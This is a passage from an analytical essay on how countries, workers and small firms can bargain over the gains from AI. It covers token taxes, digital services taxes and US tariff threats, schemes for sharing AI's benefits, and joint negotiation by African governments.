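A country's tax on API use takes money from the provider only when the two sides negotiate the price. Otherwise the country taxes its own people, which may be a reasonable way to raise money but does not redistribute AI's profits between countries. API list prices are the same worldwide, so providers would probably add a small country's tax to the bill.

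Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the tax could also price out users who can barely afford AI and widen the digital divide. It would cause deadweight loss, the value lost when a tax stops people from making purchases. They want economists to model both effects, and suggest phasing the tax in only once AI profits are very large. Under an unadjusted tax, an Odia speaker who pays five times as much as an English speaker for the same conversation would pay five times as much tax, so they propose separate rates for different languages.

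The tax would apply only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' purchases could distort investment. The Nairobi insurer would therefore pay no tax on its letter summaries, and governments would collect little from APIs, whose customers are mostly businesses. Irwin and colleagues present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favouring machines over workers, but the exemption works against that aim. An insurer that replaces its claims handlers with an API stops paying taxes on their wages and owes no token tax either.

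Checking how many tokens a provider has sold is hard because only the provider can see everything the model writes. Irwin and colleagues propose that the cloud company running the model verify the count. If that failed, the government would charge a standard rate for each type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. They acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out how to do the first two. Google runs its own models on its own machines, so under the first method it would be verifying its own count.

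Much of this may be unnecessary. If the tax is a percentage of the bill, officials can compare the provider's tax return with its customers' invoices, as they do for other sales taxes. They would need token counts mainly where a customer pays a flat monthly fee. A simpler alternative is value-added tax, which many countries already charge on imported digital services. It wouldn't single out AI, but it also wouldn't look like an attack on American companies.

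### Digital services taxes and American tariffs

Digital services taxes show what can happen when a country taxes American technology companies. *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes* (Stan, 2026) describes them as levies on the local revenue of large technology firms, most of them American. These companies sell a great deal in Europe but report little taxable profit there. By June 2026, more than a dozen countries had such a tax, including France, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom.

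In April President Trump threatened Britain with "a big tariff" over its digital services tax, according to Lacey's *The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (2026), written for the campaign group Tax Justice UK. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that on June 26 he promised a 100 percent tariff on all goods from any country that imposed such a tax on American companies, and said the tariff would override existing trade deals. A day earlier, the European Union had given final approval to a deal that caps most American tariffs on its exports at 15 percent.

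Countries responded differently to American pressure over digital taxes. Canada and Turkey gave in, according to *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. In late July, it listed taxes in force in France, Italy, Austria and Britain, and reported that Belgium was working on one. Trela (2026), in *Polska nie wycofa się z podatku cyfrowego. Jest odpowiedź na groźby Trumpa*, reported that Poland's digital affairs minister would continue work on a tax despite Trump's threat. The planned rate was up to 3 percent.

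Trump also had less legal freedom than his threat implied. In February the Supreme Court had struck down the tariffs he had imposed on most countries under emergency powers. He replaced them with a 10 percent global tariff under a law that limits it to 150 days. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows tariffs against unfair practices, but only after an investigation. The government does use this law. In July, CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported a new investigation into the European Union over fines on technology companies. In November, the US Trade Representative ruled against 14 economies in Section 301 cases about manufacturing, not digital taxes, and proposed action against them in the same announcement (USTR, 2026).

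For a small exporting country, the risk of even an unlikely tariff can outweigh the revenue from taxing foreign AI services. Suppose a country spends $500 million a year on these services and sells $5 billion of goods to the United States. A 3 percent tax on the services would raise $15 million a year. If a 100 percent US tariff halved the country's exports to the United States, and each dollar of lost sales reduced its income by 10 cents, the tariff would cost it $250 million a year. The tax would not be worth the risk if it raised the chance of such a tariff by more than 6 percentage points.

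This record is strong evidence that a country needs leverage to tax foreign providers. It is much weaker evidence that renting AI destroys leverage, because the threats of 2026 concerned access to American consumers, not American models. A country that ran every model on its own machines would have been just as exposed if it sold a lot to the United States. Canada, which sends most of its exports there, gave in even though it is rich and has a strong AI research community.

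Dependence on AI could let a government threaten another suspension of access, like the one in June, as well as tariffs. Carrying out that threat would be expensive because American companies would lose sales. Threatening tariffs costs those companies much less, so a government that already has tariffs may seldom need to threaten access.

The European record also suggests that a large market can resist American pressure for a while. Irwin and colleagues note that the European Union passed its privacy and AI laws despite American opposition. Providers want European customers even if those customers have no good alternative, and a company that left would lose the market to its rivals. Kenya's smaller market gives it much less of this protection.

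### Sharing resources, access or money

Countries that cannot tax the profits might still receive some of them if companies or richer governments chose to share. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that these companies and governments have a duty to share. They claim that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology, including people who did nothing to create it. They give five reasons: human rights, the good that sharing would do, the luck of where people are born, the shared stock of knowledge that inventors build on, and the injustice of the world economy.

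Their standard requires that people be better off, which is more demanding than giving them access to the technology. A farmer who can afford a model but gets no use from it would still have a claim. This kind of duty would not shrink as the farmer became more dependent, so the moral case for sharing doesn't rest on bargaining power.

Some companies share without being forced to. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Volvo, which let competitors use the modern seat belt for free after one of its engineers invented it in 1959. They contrast this with the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons who kept obstetric forceps secret for more than three generations. But the record of transfers between countries is discouraging. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations' aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023.

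Dennis and colleagues sort proposals for sharing AI's benefits by whether they share the resources for building AI, access to finished models, or the money AI earns. The table shows how each would affect dependence. It separates API access from open weights because they have opposite effects.

| What is shared | Examples | Effect on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing power, training, data, technical know-how | Lower, if a country gets enough of each and can keep them |
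| API access | Subsidies, lower prices in poor countries | Higher, as people come to rely on a service the provider can withdraw |
| Open weights | Free models that users can run or modify | Lower for those with machines or a choice of hosts |
| Money | Cash payments, a global fund, dividends from shares | No direct effect on technology, but recipients may come to rely on the payer |

Resources such as chips and trained engineers are the most direct way to improve a country's alternatives, but each is of limited use without the others. A university with free chips and no engineers can't train a model, and trained engineers may leave. Dennis and colleagues cite a report that only a fifth of AI researchers trained in India in 2022 stayed there. A donor might also forbid the recipient to build competing models or require it to use the donor's cloud. If a country uses computing power over the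 internet, the provider can withdraw it as easily as API access.

**Access** is probably the easiest benefit to share, because companies want more customers and governments want to promote their own industries. The American export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI. Sharing access is also the form of sharing most likely to create dependence that weakens a country's later bargaining position. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful country could supply models on generous terms, wait until another country's public services relied on them, and then threaten to withdraw them. The recipient could end up more vulnerable than if it had never received the offer.

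Access may also spread without anyone's help. In early 2025, Dennis and colleagues calculated that sending a million tokens to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and getting a million back cost $18, or about 17 percent of a month's average income in Ethiopia. At December 2026 prices, the same volume costs 60 cents on GPT-6 Luna, but $48 on Claude Fable 5.2. A programme to subsidise access to everyday abilities may no longer be worthwhile.

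Recipients can spend money on whatever they need most, which may not be AI. Dennis and colleagues discuss the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous profits they make. The promise is easy to make before the profits exist, but investors have a strong reason to escape it afterwards. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised the rest to a non-profit, but by early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investment.

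Owning shares in AI companies would give countries a claim on AI's gains that is harder to take back than a promise to share them. Under one proposal, a public body would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. A government could do something similar alone by having its pension fund buy shares in listed chip and cloud companies. It would need no bargaining leverage, because anyone can buy those shares. But the share price already reflects the profits investors expect, so the investment would mainly insure the country against missing out if AI companies do far better than expected. Poor countries would find this insurance hardest to afford because they have little to invest.

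### Negotiating together

Users can improve their position by acting together. In an essay for the Atlantic Council, Yasmine Abdillahi argues that African governments should adopt a common African Union position on access to frontier AI. Each government now negotiates separately with Washington and the technology companies, and accepts poor terms because it is weak. She thinks the continent's free trade area is the most credible framework for a joint approach.

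Countries can gain leverage by bargaining together, because many concessions cost a provider about the same however many countries benefit. Suppose it would cost a provider $50 million a year to accept mobile-money payments across Africa and give public services a year's notice of any withdrawal. If each of 54 countries brings in $2 million of profit a year, the provider would rather lose any one of them than agree. Together they bring in $108 million, so it should agree if it believes they would all leave otherwise.

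Convincing the provider that the countries would leave is hard. If they join together, the provider would lose more from a cut-off, but their own alternatives would be no better. If their ministries couldn't work without the service, the provider could refuse their demands and expect them to stay. The threat would be credible only if the countries had somewhere to go, such as a shared open-weight model or a Chinese supplier.

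Members of a bargaining bloc may also prefer deals of their own. Dennis and colleagues mention a $1 billion digital programme for Kenya by Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which includes an innovation lab in Nairobi. A Kenyan government that expected such investments might hesitate to join a confrontation with American providers. Companies could break up a bloc by offering its largest members good terms first.

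Abdillahi's main precedent is from the 1990s, when the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and restricted its export. American companies sold weaker versions of their security products abroad or left foreign markets. The controls collapsed because open-source software made them hard to enforce, businesses wanted to sell the stronger products, and Europe opposed them collectively. The European Union first won easier access for its members, and African countries benefited later without shaping the result.

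Abdillahi concludes that Africa should bargain as Europe did. The same history also supports a less demanding strategy, which is to rely on open-weight models. African users got strong encryption without bargaining for it, largely because anyone could copy open-source software. Open-weight models may do more for African users than taking part in negotiations would, as long as developers keep releasing them. A common African position would matter much more if those releases stopped.

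Abdillahi calls joint negotiation the most urgent option because building computing capacity takes years, but she expects the African Union to move slowly. Its 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and data protection came into force only in 2023. The Union does have some agreement to build on, since 54 states endorsed a declaration on AI in April 2025.

Governments that negotiate jointly could achieve more on some issues than on others. Notice periods, published criteria for restrictions and an appeals procedure would be a small burden on the United States and its companies, but a token tax would take money from them and invite retaliation. Irwin and colleagues expect a group of countries to be harder to intimidate than one, and suggest that a coalition introduce the tax together. But Trump's threat in June was aimed at European countries that already belong to the world's most powerful trading bloc,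 so a coalition would not be safe from tariffs. African governments would have a better chance if they asked for the less burdensome concessions first.

Poor countries are also missing from many of the forums where governments set rules for AI. Dennis and colleagues cite a United Nations study of seven recent international agreements and initiatives on AI. The rich countries of the G7 took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none.

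### Workers and small firms in rich countries

Workers in rich countries face a different bargaining problem, because AI improves their employers' alternatives. Suppose an employee's work is worth 100 to a firm, she could earn 40 elsewhere, and the firm would get nothing without her. An equal split of the remaining 60 gives her 70. If the firm could instead use a model that leaves it with 50 after paying for it, only 10 remains to split, and her pay falls by 25 to 45, even though she does the same job as well as before. If the model leaves the firm with more than 60, the firm replaces her.

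An open-weight model can weaken an employee's bargaining position as much as an equally good API can, and perhaps more if it costs the firm less. Open weights can therefore protect a firm from its provider without protecting its employees' bargaining position.

History suggests that the gains from higher productivity can take a long time to reach workers. Irwin and colleagues point to Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when output per worker rose quickly but real wages stagnated. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who argue that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it makes workers more productive and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Dennis and colleagues cite similar American research, which found that productivity rose but workers' share of income shrank in industries and regions that adopted more robots.

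An American worker has an advantage over a Kenyan worker because she votes in the country where the leading providers are based, and her government can tax their profits without fearing American tariffs. That advantage might not last. Irwin and colleagues worry that governments will care less about citizens once most of their revenue comes from AI instead of wages, much as some oil-rich states can ignore their people. They conclude that governments should pass new taxes early. But a token tax would also make a government's income depend on AI, so the early law would have to specify who receives the money.

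Small firms in rich countries each have little leverage, because they buy at list prices and on standard terms. Competition with one another may matter more than their relationship with the provider. Suppose AI cuts an accounting firm's cost of preparing a tax return from $100 to $60. If every rival can rent the same model, they will all lower their prices, and customers will get most of the $40 saving. The firm will then depend on the model, because it must keep paying for it to stay in business, but it won't be much richer.

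The same competition protects a small firm from price rises. If the provider charged $10 more per return, every firm would face the higher cost and could pass most of it on to customers. The small firm is in more danger if its larger rivals have negotiated discounts, or if the provider starts preparing tax returns itself. It would then bear the higher cost alone, and opening the AI market to more model developers would help only if one of them offered it terms as good as its rivals'.
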